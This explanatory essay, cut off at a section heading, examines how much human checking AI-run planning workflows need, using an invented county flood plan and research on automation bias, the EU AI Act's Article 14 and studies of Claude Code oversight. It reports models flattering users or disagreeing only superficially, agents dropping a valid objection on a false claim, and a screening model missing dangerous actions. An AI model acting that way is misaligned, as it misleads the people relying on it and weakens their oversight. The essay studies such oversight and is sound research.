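# How much a human should check in AI-run planning and deliberation

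## What an AI-run deliberative workflow is and where a person can check it

An AI-run deliberative workflow is a process in which AI systems work through a question in several phases to produce a recommendation or a plan. The systems are usually large language models (LLMs), programs that produce text in response to text. Developers often add tools for searching, calculating and reading files, and a model that uses such tools to work through a task over many steps is called an agent. Each phase produces something, such as a list of options, that the next phase starts from. One person, the facilitator, starts the workflow, steers it between phases and accepts or rejects the result.

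A check is any human examination of a product, from glancing at it to tracing each claim to its source. A checkpoint is a point where the workflow stops until a person responds. Checks take time, and people often use an AI system to save time, so the facilitator has to decide which phases to check and how thoroughly.

### An invented example: the county flood plan

Suppose a river flooded 400 homes in a county three years ago. The county engineer has $40 million to spend and asks an AI system for a flood-protection plan. She is the facilitator, and the work has five phases. A consequential error, meaning one that would change the recommendation or make the plan fail, can occur in any of them.

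The first phase frames the question in a one-page brief that sets out what the plan must achieve and the criteria for judging it. If the brief measures benefit by the market value of the property protected, a street of cheap rented houses counts for little however many people live there, and that weighting carries over into every later phase.

Next the system gathers about 200 claims, with their sources, into an evidence file that covers river-gauge records, flood maps and building costs. The typical error at this step is an outdated number. For example, the system takes the peak flow of a once-in-a-century flood from a study that predates a large housing development upstream. The true figure is now a fifth higher, so a levee built to the old one is too low.

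The system generates a list of six options from the brief and the evidence. The list leaves out buying the lowest-lying homes and moving their residents, which may be the cheapest protection. No statement in the list is false, so a reader who checks only for false statements will miss the omission.

In the fourth phase, several agents argue over the options and leave a record of objections and replies. One agent objects that the favoured levee would push water onto a town downstream. Another replies, wrongly, that state engineers have already ruled out that risk, and the agents drop the objection.

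The last product is a 40-page recommendation to build the levee. Its summary gives the cost as $31 million, but a table on page 34 lists another $12 million for pumps that the levee needs to work. The total of $43 million exceeds the budget.

Researchers have built systems for several parts of such work. *Community HydroAgent* (2026) describes an LLM workflow that coordinates the steps around a flood model, from preparing the scheme to publishing the bulletin. It includes human review, but it forecasts floods and does not plan defences. The survey *Large Language Model Powered Intelligent Urban Agents* (2025) covers PlanGPT, an agent that drafts and evaluates planning documents, and projects in which agents play planners and residents in a discussion. *Generative AI-assisted Participatory Modeling in Socio-Environmental Planning under Deep Uncertainty* (2026) proposes using LLMs in the framing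 phase to turn a planning problem into a conceptual model and then into a program. According to the paper, the method saves time and lets people take part with less knowledge, but the resulting program may contain errors.

*Beyond the Townhall* (2026) gives a real case of slanted framing, from a street project in Lausanne. The researchers built two agents to discuss the project with the public and gave both the same pack of facts and prepared answers, which they had written from the city's planning documents. Some of those answers treated objections as products of habit or opposition, and some participants thought the agents favoured the project. People wrote the pack, so the slant did not originate with the model. Because both agents drew all their knowledge from that pack, comparing their answers would not have exposed the problem.

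### Three systems that already deliberate

ArgsBase (Turkstra, Nabhani and Al-Khatib, 2026), an interface in which one person deliberates with several models, comes closest to the county's critique phase. A moderator model sets the agenda, assigns roles and decides who speaks next. Two other models make proposals, defend them and answer criticism. A fourth model takes no part in the conversation but updates a side panel with a summary, points of agreement, open questions and a map of the arguments. The person must speak at least once every three turns. At first, the moderator model did not reliably enforce all the turn-taking rules, so the developers moved some of them into ordinary software.

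All twelve people who tried ArgsBase agreed that it helped them consider multiple perspectives. The study recorded their opinions of the tool but did not measure whether they made better decisions or noticed mistakes. Turkstra and colleagues acknowledge that, judging by user feedback, the models may try to please the user or disagree only superficially. When given a fallacious argument, the models tended to change the subject instead of naming the fallacy. A long record of objections would therefore give the county engineer only weak evidence that anyone had seriously tested the levee.

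The Habermas Machine drafts statements of common ground for a group. Participants write down their opinions on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafts many candidate group statements, a second predicts how each participant would rank them, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick a winner. The participants then rank and critique the leading statements, and the machine uses their critiques to draft a revised set. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 participants, who preferred its statements to those of human mediators. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56% preferred the AI statements, and that critics doubt endorsement alone can make such mediation legitimate.

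People check the Habermas Machine's work between rounds, and each of them knows their own opinion, which the machine can only estimate. The effort this takes limits how widely the machine can be used. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that participants must still read, write and return as the discussion evolves, and proposes handing the task to AI representatives. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes a similar loop without people. In each of five rounds, a mediator model drafts statements, agents standing in for lawmakers rate them, and the statement with the highest average rating goes forward. The agents' positions stay fixed and they never address one another, so the outcome depends on how the mediator represents them.

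The third case needed no special software. One person had five AI systems (Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3.0, GPT-5.2, Grok and DeepSeek) hold a structured convention on AI alignment and human collective intelligence. The systems could not communicate across platforms, so the organiser prompted all five at once, synthesised the replies and relayed the result for another round. The convention produced a paper of about 30 pages proposing a framework for governing AI that reserves decisions for human bodies. The organiser says that nobody has tested the framework in practice and that the method depends heavily on the skill of the person relaying the messages. That person handled every intermediate product, which is more than most facilitators will do, but did not have to verify any of them. The organiser also expected most readers of the paper to stop at the summary.

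### What a facilitator can do at a checkpoint

Software for building agents already includes checkpoints. LangChain's *human in the loop* documentation page lists four responses a person can give when an agent pauses before using a tool: approve the action, edit it, reject it with feedback, or answer a question from the agent. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026), a draft standard from the company Brightbeam AI, proposes recording approvals, rejections, modifications and requests for changes as separate events, and storing each human edit with its reason. An auditor can then see who changed the levee's height and why.

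These responses describe what the person decided, not how they reached the decision. A person can approve the work after a ten-second glance or after two days in the archives. A facilitator can examine the work by tracing it, sampling it or redoing it independently before choosing a response.

| Kind of check | What the county engineer does | What can still escape her |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Accepts the option list as it stands | Anything she did not look for |
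| Edit | Adds home buy-outs to the list herself | Errors elsewhere in the list |
| Ask for a redo | Returns the brief and asks for a criterion that counts residents | New errors in the second version |
| Trace | Opens the source behind the peak-flow figure | Omissions, and errors in the source |
| Sample | Traces 20 of the 200 claims in the evidence file | Errors among the other 180 |
| Redo independently | Has a colleague calculate the peak flow from gauge records without seeing the AI system's figure | Errors common to both calculations, such as a faulty gauge |

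Tracing a figure to its source can mislead when the source itself is flawed. The county's peak-flow figure matches the study exactly, and the engineer could spot the error only from the study's date. A colleague who started from the gauge records would get a different number, but would have to repeat the work, and the engineer would still have to find out which number is right.

Sampling works better for judging the file as a whole than for finding a particular mistake. If 10 of the 200 claims are wrong and the engineer checks 20 at random, she has about a 66% chance of picking at least one wrong claim and learning that the file needs more work. If only the peak-flow figure is wrong, her chance of picking it is 10%. Both numbers assume that she recognises every wrong claim she checks. She can improve her odds by checking the figures that determine the design instead of choosing at random,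 provided she knows which they are.

### Each step, each phase, or only the end

An agent takes many small steps within a phase. Gathering the county's evidence might involve 300 searches, downloads and calculations, and an engineer who checked each step would face 300 requests before she saw any options. She could instead check the work at four points between phases and then review the final document, or review only the 40-page document at the end.

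*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, finds three common arrangements. An agent may pause for approval before every potentially consequential action, act first and present the result for inspection, or run freely and stop only at a risk signal such as an irreversible operation or low confidence. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) argues that specific events should trigger human involvement, because continuous intervention would cancel the efficiency gained from automation. Both papers are about agents that take actions, where an irreversible operation is fairly easy to define. Deliberation offers fewer such signals. A workflow could stop when two sources give different peak flows, but the county's file contains one outdated study and nothing that contradicts it, so the workflow wouldn't stop.

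Waiting until the end has a different drawback. If the engineer objects to the criteria only after reading the recommendation, the option list, the critique and the 40 pages will all have been based on a brief she rejects. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants who returned to an agent's completed work to look for errors asked for a way to change its assumptions retroactively. The paper suggests that future systems let a user correct an earlier step and continue from there. Late corrections would then take less work, but the user would still have to notice the faulty assumption in a finished document.

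### Which functions the workflow automates

Engineers had to decide how much to automate long before language models existed. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate and how far. It distinguishes four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing a decision or action, and carrying the action out. A designer can set each one anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, so a system may collect all the data automatically and leave the choice to a person.

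Gathering evidence is mostly acquisition, with some analysis where the system summarises what it found. Critiquing the options is analysis. Generating options and writing the recommendation are both part of choosing, because the system narrows the field when it lists options and picks from the list when it recommends one. An engineer who accepts a list of six options without asking what is missing has therefore handed over part of the choice, even if she makes the final decision herself. Carrying out the plan is outside the workflow, since the county board approves the funding and contractors build the levee.

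Framing fits the scheme badly because the framing phase defines the task, while the four functions start from a task that somebody has already defined. Choosing is the closest match, since the criteria largely determine which option wins.

Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to Kaber, agree with him that models of this type may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions can differ from what happens in real ones. The engineer can use the scheme to see which parts of the work she has delegated, but researchers have to measure whether she will notice a wrong peak flow.

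### Automation bias and detection rate

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias as over-reliance on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. The hiring study *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes an older definition by Mosier and colleagues that separates omission errors, in which a person overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it, from commission errors, in which the person follows wrong advice. The engineer makes an omission error if she fails to notice the missing buy-outs because the critique did not mention them. She makes a commission error if she approves the peak flow despite having a newer, higher estimate on her desk.

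Some of the evidence for automation bias comes from aviation and monitoring tasks with older, non-AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also cites evidence from AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and notes that the size of the effect appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the person is. The county therefore cannot use a rate measured in aviation or medicine to predict how often its engineer will approve a bad number.

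The detection rate is the share of a document's errors that a check finds. If the recommendation contains ten errors and the engineer finds six, her detection rate is 60%, and the other four are escaped errors unless a later check catches them. In ordinary work nobody knows how many errors a document contains, so researchers insert a known number of planted errors and count how many a reader finds.

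A check with a detection rate of *d* leaves an average of *n*(1 − *d*) out of *n* errors. A second check with a rate of 50% would cut the engineer's four remaining errors to two, but only if its chance of finding an error does not depend on what she missed. That is doubtful when both readers trust the same polished summary, because the second is then likely to miss the same errors as the first. The detection rate also counts every error equally, so a reader who corrects nine misspelt street names but misses the error in the peak flow has a rate of 90%, even though the levee is still too low.

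## The case for human judgement at every phase

A plan can be free of errors and still rest on choices its readers would reject, which a detection rate does not measure. Supporters of human judgement at every phase, including philosophers, digital-rights campaigners and organisers of citizens' assemblies, therefore want a person to make or knowingly accept the choices that shape the result, wherever in the workflow they occur. Not all of them ask for a formal checkpoint after each phase.

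### Value choices that no fact-check reveals

In *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, 2026 guidelines from the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, Helming and Marsh compare two answers to how best to reduce traffic congestion. One recommends charging drivers at busy times, because this cuts peak traffic and raises money. The other recommends more public transport, because it serves all income groups and reduces emissions. A fact-check would find no errors in either answer. They differ because "best" means most efficient in the first and fairest in the second, and an official who sees only one may not notice that the chatbot had to choose a meaning.

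The county's flood plan can contain a choice of this kind in every phase, even if every fact in it is correct.

| Phase | Value choice | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | The brief measures benefit by property value | Tenants of cheap houses |
| Evidence | The file gives the middle of the estimated range for the peak flow, not the top | Residents, if the next flood is near the top |
| Options | The list covers only ways to keep water away from homes, so buy-outs never appear | Households that would rather take the money and move |
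| Critique | The agents agree that a four-inch rise in flood level downstream is minor | The town downstream, whose residents have no vote in the county |
| Recommendation | The levee protects 380 of the 400 homes, which the summary presents as a 95% success | The other 20 households |

The choice in the evidence phase is the easiest to mistake for a technical one. A levee built for the top of the range costs more and may never need the extra height, while one built for the middle is cheaper but more likely to fail. Gauge records don't show how much money the extra safety is worth. Philosophers call this problem inductive risk. When the evidence is uncertain, a person who accepts a conclusion also decides which mistake would be worse. *AIMED* (Rivelli, 2025), a philosophical paper on when AI may assist ethical deliberation, gives the example of approving an unsafe drug or rejecting a safe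 one.

If the engineer settled all the values in the brief and let the system apply them, she would deal with the property-value criterion but not the town downstream. To cover the town, she would have to foresee the four-inch rise before the system had proposed a levee. A brief that tells the system to count all residents equally leaves open whether it means residents of the county or everyone along the river. Rivelli argues more generally that turning an abstract norm into a concrete action takes judgement about the situation, and that this judgement belongs to the people in it.

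The engineer therefore has a reason to look at the later phases. Whether she would notice anything there is a separate question.

### A person who can give reasons

Suppose the owner of one of the 20 unprotected homes asks the county board why the levee stops short of her street. If the engineer answers that the system ranked this route first, that explains how the route was chosen but doesn't justify it. Rivelli argues that giving a reason means endorsing a claim and taking responsibility for it. A model can produce the same sentences but cannot take responsibility for them, so in his view it can "display an argument" but not assert it.

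A sceptic could reply that a sound argument for the route stays sound whoever wrote it. Rivelli answers that the model's text is only a candidate reason until a person has assessed and adopted it. This answer is more convincing about responsibility than about truth, since the model's argument may be correct before anyone adopts it. The homeowner is entitled to a person who has examined the argument and will answer for it.

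That claim supports a demanding check at the end more clearly than a check in each phase. Rivelli himself allows AI a large role in what he calls the context of discovery, where people look for possible solutions, and excludes it from the context of justification, where they defend one. His workflow has four stages:

1. Text-analysis software maps the literature on a problem, and people use the results to write a brief.
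2. Experts state the guiding principle and work with an LLM to turn it into several competing step-by-step proposals.
3. A committee of different people, working without AI, chooses or amends a proposal or rejects them all. It records its reasons and any dissent.
4. After adoption, people monitor the effects and revise the proposal if it disappoints.

People take part in every stage, but only the third excludes the AI completely. Under this scheme, the county engineer could let the system generate options freely, provided that she and her colleagues then defended the chosen one in their own words. They would still need to know which options the system left out, because the homeowner may ask about buy-outs.

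*From Efficiency to Deliberation* (Ohren, Calderón Lüning and colleagues, 2026) questions whether one supervisor is enough. Ohren and colleagues argue that a single human in the loop stands in for all of society's interests and often lacks the power to challenge the system's basic assumptions. The engineer is well placed to judge the height of a levee, but no better placed than a flooded tenant to decide how much the tenant's losses should count. If Ohren and colleagues are right, the county needs other people at its checkpoints, and more checks by the engineer would not replace them. Rivelli accepts part of this and suggests that citizens' panels could join the committee stage.

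### Judging the end without seeing the middle

*Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) compares reasoning, dialogue and imagination to muscles that weaken without exercise. The paper comes from DemocracyNext, an institute that promotes citizens' assemblies. In one of the paper's examples, an organiser gives a language model the transcripts of a group's discussion, then presents the resulting themes to the group as "what you said". Practitioners describe the effect as a "layer of plastic wrap" between people and their own work.

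Chwalisz and colleagues object to handing over the work of making sense of what people said, but not to all automation. Automating transcription, translation and scheduling takes away almost none of participants' practice at deliberating. An automated first-pass summary does some of their work for them, but the time saved may justify that if they can question and revise the summary.

The flood plan shows why skipping phases could weaken a final review. An engineer who never saw the critique does not know that an agent warned of the danger to the town downstream. If she never saw the option list either, she can compare the levee only with the alternatives in the final document. She could go back to the earlier records, but she would need a reason to open them.

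The evidence for lasting damage to judgement is thin. Chwalisz and colleagues distinguish tools that leave a skill intact once they are removed from tools that erode it, but they acknowledge that many technologies have not been tested this way, so they have to reason about the likely effects. They are also concerned mainly with citizens who develop their abilities through assemblies, not with one official judging one plan. Airlines do act on a similar worry about individuals. They encourage pilots to fly by hand occasionally to maintain their skills, according to *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column republished in The Straits Times.

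A person who skips the middle of a process can sometimes still judge the result. Engineers can review bridge designs they did not draw, largely because they know how to draw one. Chwalisz and colleagues leave open the hardest case, in which a tool produces a measurably better recommendation and the participants understand why it is better but could not have produced it themselves. A county that mainly wants a safe levee might accept that arrangement, while an assembly that exists partly to train citizens has more reason to refuse it.

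### What AlgorithmWatch asks officials to look for

Much official guidance tells staff to check AI output but names only false statements and obvious bias as things to look for. Helming and Marsh name five other things a chatbot can influence: the goal, whose interests come first, the account of causes and effects, the options and trade-offs, and the justification for the recommendation. If a chatbot could affect any of these, their full procedure applies to the workflow, though staff need not repeat it for every prompt. Copying data from documents into a table would not normally require the procedure, but someone should still check the copy.

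The procedure's first principle is to treat each output "as a first draft that reflects choices you didn't make". One person doing the work is its named owner, and a second person checks how the owner used the chatbot. In the guidelines' worked example, an official writing a brief on traffic lists the stakeholders, their interests and the likely trade-offs before opening the chatbot. He labels everything he adds later, so his manager can see where the chatbot may have changed his view of the problem. The county engineer could make such a list before the framing phase. If it included the town downstream, she could compare the critique with it.

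Helming and Marsh also suggest that the owner repeat a question with a different audience or concern. If the recommendation changes, that suggests the chatbot is telling people what they want to hear. Another test is to attach different source names to the same argument, which can reveal whether the chatbot discounts it because of who made it. Under the guidelines, when several officials receive similar answers, they should suspect a shared influence before assuming independent agreement. The same caution applies to agreement among the county's agents if they all run on one model.

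The owner then keeps a short record of what the chatbot contributed, what they accepted or doubted, and which other framings they considered. If the record shows that the owner didn't seriously challenge the chatbot's contributions, the second person returns the work.

The guidelines include no test of whether officials who follow them make better decisions. Helming and Marsh wrote for people who type questions into chatbots, and they warn that their examples may not apply directly to agents. In a workflow with several phases, agents send each other many important prompts that the owner did not write and may never see.

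### Workshops that slowed people down on purpose

Ohren and colleagues tried a more collective approach they call democracy-in-the-loop, in which a group of participants, instead of one operator, questions the AI system and helps adjust it while using it. In 2024 about 70 people attended workshops in Brussels, Madrid, Kraków and Dublin on how the EU could support a fair transition for workers as AI changes the labour market. The participants used a chatbot built on GPT-4 that drew on ten academic papers, ten policy documents and ten news articles.

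The designers added obstacles they called "meaningful frictions" to make people stop and think. The group had to agree on one prompt, which a facilitator typed in, so participants could not question the chatbot privately. A 30-question quiz assigned each person one of eight personas, such as "technology skeptic", that influenced how the chatbot framed its answers. The designers showed this profiling openly, unlike most online services, and many participants criticised the personas as polarising. People could also see and select the sources. The chatbot replied with deliberately flat one-page policy briefs, and participants questioned what these left out.

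According to Ohren and colleagues, having to agree on a prompt led groups to discuss the questions underlying the topic instead of going straight to solutions. If the county's residents had to agree on the brief like this, someone might well ask why it counted property and not people.

The researchers relied on field notes and hour-long debriefs with the facilitators. They had no comparison group without the frictions and did not measure how many errors participants found or whether their conclusions improved. Half of the Brussels participants came mainly from policymaking bodies, and the Dublin group worked in technology and design, so many of them may have been readier than most people to question a chatbot. The frictions also took time and skilled facilitation. Sessions lasted two and a half to five hours, and a county that held one for each phase of its flood plan would need five sessions.

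Frictions can also steer people. Ohren and colleagues acknowledge that whoever designs frictions holds power and that poorly designed ones can become tools of manipulation. They propose making the design choices visible and, where possible, letting participants change them.

### A proposal for contesting each clause

*Democracy-in-the-loop* slows people down before and during their use of the AI. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes tools for challenging a group statement after the AI has drafted it. Software would link every clause to the contributions that seem to have shaped it. To test a link, the software would remove the linked contribution, regenerate the clause and measure the change.

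A participant who felt misrepresented could challenge a clause, normally up to three times per round, with a higher limit for members of under-represented groups. Objections from a set share of participants, such as 20%, would force the group to reconsider. Facilitators could veto any output but would have to document why, and no statement would become final until people had voted for it.

The paper illustrates the process with 200 people discussing urban transport. The draft mentions "inclusive design" but omits wheelchair-accessible vehicles, the main concern of a group of 12. One of them challenges the clause and chooses from three alternative wordings, and the system logs the change. A fact-checker would have had no reason to object to the original clause. But the method works only if someone has raised the point. If nobody had proposed home buy-outs to the county, there would be no contribution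 to trace, and no one would see that they were missing.

The paper proposes a design and reports no results from implementing it. It suggests comparing the design with human facilitation and with AI mediation like the Habermas Machine, using 150 people in each condition, and removing the tracing and the challenges in turn to see what each contributes. It estimates that facilitators would need 30 minutes to review a deliberation with 500 participants, four hours for 5,000 and more than 24 hours for 50,000.

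### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires providers, the developers of AI systems, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Providers must build in oversight measures, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation using the system) to carry out, or do both. These measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context.

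The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- stop the system safely.

The Article also requires that they be able to remain aware of automation bias, particularly with systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions. That description fits a planning workflow well. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. The Article does not require a check after every phase.

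Knowing about automation bias protects people only modestly against it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The county engineer may know all about automation bias and still approve 40 pages on a Friday afternoon because the board meets on Monday, a deadline the system's provider did not set.

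### Whether a planning workflow would be covered

Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first is AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices and machinery. The second covers uses in eight areas, which INNOQ's *Annex III* lists as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

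An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties. For the eight areas, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI in regulated products, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

A European authority that used the county's workflow would probably fall outside these rules, since public planning is not on the list. The nearest area is critical infrastructure, but the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page limits it to safety components in managing and operating services such as road traffic and water supply. One example is an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. The county's workflow recommends a levee but does not operate it. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* also reports that the Commission's draft guidelines exclude systems with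 no direct protective function.

That conclusion could change with the final guidelines, and it depends on how the authority uses the system. The Austrian regulator RTR lists access to essential public services and benefits as a high-risk area. If the authority used the same software to decide which households qualify for relocation payments, the duties might apply.

### Oversight that excuses a flawed system

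Ben Green, a scholar of government algorithms, argues that rules requiring human oversight legitimise flawed systems without correcting them. Suppose the county's software measures flood damage by property value. The board might refuse to buy the software if it ran without human review, but accept it because an engineer signs each plan. Her signature would reassure the public while the software went on giving too little weight to damage to cheap homes.

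Others have made related complaints about the AI Act. A critic quoted in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, says too many people see oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about AI once a human is looking. The forum post *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* objects that the law relies on human oversight without evidence that such oversight works.

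Supporters of human judgement reply that they want people to do more than sign off on the AI's work. Helming and Marsh list rubber-stamping among the risks, and they tell reviewers to return work that lacks a record of prompts, checks and changes. Rivelli discusses the danger that a committee will present the AI's output as a human decision. In his workflow, the committee compares several proposals instead of approving or rejecting one, and it must write its own justification. Each proposal sets out explicit steps, which he expects people to fault more easily than a persuasive essay.

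These defences are plausible, but Rivelli reports no test of them. A committee could compare three levee designs with great care and never consider buy-outs. A written record proves that someone did some checking, but measuring how much the checking catches would require detection rates. Under the guidelines, teams should look for recurring problems, such as the same missing stakeholders, but the team in the guidelines' example updates its advice to staff and keeps using the same chatbots. Green's objection therefore still applies unless the organisation is also willing to repair or abandon a system that keeps needing the same correction.

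### Blame without control

Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, for a person in an automated system. That person "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities when the overall system malfunctions", according to her 2019 paper, as quoted in The Straits Times. The county engineer would be in that position if she received the 40 pages two days before the board's vote and could only accept them or leave the county without a plan for another year, because investigators would find her signature on the plan if the levee later failed.

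Checks in earlier phases could give her more control, because she could correct the brief before later phases built on it. Helming and Marsh say organisations should plan time for checking even under pressure, and Article 14 requires that overseers be able to override and stop high-risk systems.

More checkpoints help only if she has the time, knowledge and authority to use them. Otherwise she just signs five times instead of once, and the repeated approvals may wear down her attention. She would look more responsible for the levee but have hardly any more influence over it. To avoid this, the county would have to let her reopen an earlier phase and accept the delay that follows.

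## The case for fewer human checks

Supporters of fewer checks point out that if the county engineer spends an hour confirming building costs, she has an hour less to check the peak flow. Many of these supporters build or sell AI agents and stand to gain if supervision becomes less of a burden. They still want the engineer to review the flood plan, but to check fewer parts of it, and they disagree about how to choose those parts.

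### Three versions of the view

| Version | What the county engineer does | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A few decisive points | Checks the brief, the peak flow and the choice of option, and skips the rest | Someone knows in advance where consequential errors are likely |
| Pause when uncertain | Answers the system's questions and interrupts when she sees a problem | The system recognises its own doubtful steps |
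| Automated screening | Reads the finished plan and anything a second program has flagged | The program catches what she would have caught |

Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, argues in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* for placing human checks at a few decisive points. He says a bank should be able to explain what risk each checkpoint controls. A large transfer to a new recipient may need a human check, while an agent that assembles documents within tight permissions may not. He would decide by the effect on the customer, the money at risk, the uncertainty and whether anyone can undo the action. By those criteria, the peak flow would be a strong candidate for a human check, because a county can't easily raise a levee once it has built one. Pan adds that the industry still needs evidence on which checkpoints catch serious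 problems and which only add delay, so a bank can't yet use his principle to decide which ones to drop. *Harness Engineering*, an article on Martin Fowler's software site about the rules and tools around a coding agent, also favours directing human input to where it matters most rather than eliminating it.

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, prefers to let the system run until it is unsure. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) argues that a person must be able to step in when it matters, but advises against rules that require approval of every action. In a sample of 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reason for stopping, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches.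 A flood-planning system that did the same might ask the engineer to choose between a levee and buy-outs, but it would probably not stop to question the outdated peak flow. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments.

*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) combines the two approaches. Developers set some checkpoints in advance, and the program coordinating the agents can request a review when it detects unusual behaviour or rising costs.

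Automated screening can reduce human checks further. By default, Claude Code asks permission before it runs a command or changes a file, and users accept 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In auto mode, fixed rules let routine actions through and a second model judges the riskier ones. If that model blocks an action, Claude has to look for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops Claude and asks the user. Anthropic reports that the screening model still misses some dangerous actions, and says it should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. The model also judges actions, such as deleting a shared file, whereas for the flood plan it would have to judge claims, such as whether state engineers ruled out flooding downstream.

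### Attention as a limited budget

In all three versions, human attention is the scarce input. In *Harness engineering*, an OpenAI team whose agents wrote about a million lines of code calls human time and attention its "one truly scarce resource." *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) says supervisors of many agents increasingly have to decide which ones deserve scrutiny, since nobody can follow them all.

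Suppose the engineer has ten hours for the 200 claims in the evidence file. If she divides the time evenly, she has three minutes per claim, enough to match a number to its source but hardly enough to notice that the source is out of date. If she checks only the 20 claims that determine the design, she has half an hour for each. The value of checking a claim depends on the product of the chance that it is wrong, the harm if it is, and the chance that she would notice. Dividing the time evenly makes sense only if that product is about the same for every claim, which is not true of the flood plan.

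But she has to estimate those quantities before she checks anything. If she assumes that the effect on the downstream town is minor, she will spend no time on the claim that would prove her wrong. Spreading her time evenly offers some protection against a bad guess, so she might keep an hour or two for claims picked at random. She could also ask an AI system to rank the claims. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 25% of developers said they used AI to decide which changes to concentrate on. But if the model that wrote the plan also ranks the claims, it might overlook the effect on the town too.

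*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) gives another reason why more requests can make oversight worse. It compares a guard program that refers five of a coding agent's actions to a person each day with one that refers 500. In its model, each referral uses up some of the person's attention and makes automatic approval more likely, so the guard that refers more actions gets the worse outcome. This result is calculated from scored agent actions rather than observed in people at work, and it depends on an assumed rate of fatigue, which experiments with permission prompts can test more directly.

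### Who makes the decisions in coding sessions

People who use coding agents already delegate execution decisions far more than planning decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by roughly 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model identified the meaningful decisions in each transcript and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions included what to do, which approach to take and what would count as finished. Execution decisions included which files to change and which commands to run. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

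Users gave few instructions. A typical session had about four exchanges, and Claude took around ten actions per instruction. It took about 16 when it made more than 80% of the planning decisions, and about eight when users made more than 80% of the execution decisions.

This division applies only loosely to the flood plan, because programmers plan before they build the product, while the county's product is itself a plan. Choosing the criteria, narrowing the options and picking the levee would all count as planning under Anthropic's definition. An engineer who copied the programmers would make most of those decisions and delegate the searching, calculating and drafting. The study therefore supports leaving the 300 searches unchecked more than it supports skipping checks on whole phases.

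A transcript shows who stated a decision, but not whether the user thought it over or read Claude's last reply before typing the next instruction. The classifier must also assign credit when Claude proposes an approach and the user agrees, as happens at many checkpoints. Anthropic compared some labels with automatic records and found code changes in over 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code. That comparison tests whether the classifier identified the kind of work correctly, not whether it credited the right party with each decision. Some sessions may be too long and complex for human readers to determine who made each decision, and the data don't cover what happened to the work afterwards.

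### From approving each step to interrupting

As users gain experience, they also skip manual approval more often and interrupt more often. In Anthropic's February study, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among those with 750 sessions. Users with about ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work, from when Claude starts until it stops), while more experienced users interrupted around 9%.

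Anthropic interprets this as a shift, as users gain experience, from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but other explanations also fit. The software requires approvals by default, so some people may simply have taken time to change the setting. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start than those who gave up earlier.

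Not every interruption means that someone caught an error, either. About 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, but 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Neither figure measures how many errors users missed. Software, as Anthropic notes, is also unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before release, but the county has no comparable test for a levee.

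Interviews and surveys suggest that people choose what to check for both good and bad reasons. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 30.8% of the software practitioners surveyed reviewed changes step by step. Interviewees tended to supervise the agent less closely as they grew more confident in it, and one said they had almost stopped reviewing under pressure to deliver. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers skimmed, read the agent's plan instead of following its work, and treated passing tests as a sign of correct code. It describes these habits as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) looked more closely when the stakes were high, but their interest in the task and the time available also mattered. An engineer more interested in hydrology than budgets might catch the wrong peak flow but miss the $12 million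 for pumps.

### A company whose reviewers could not keep up

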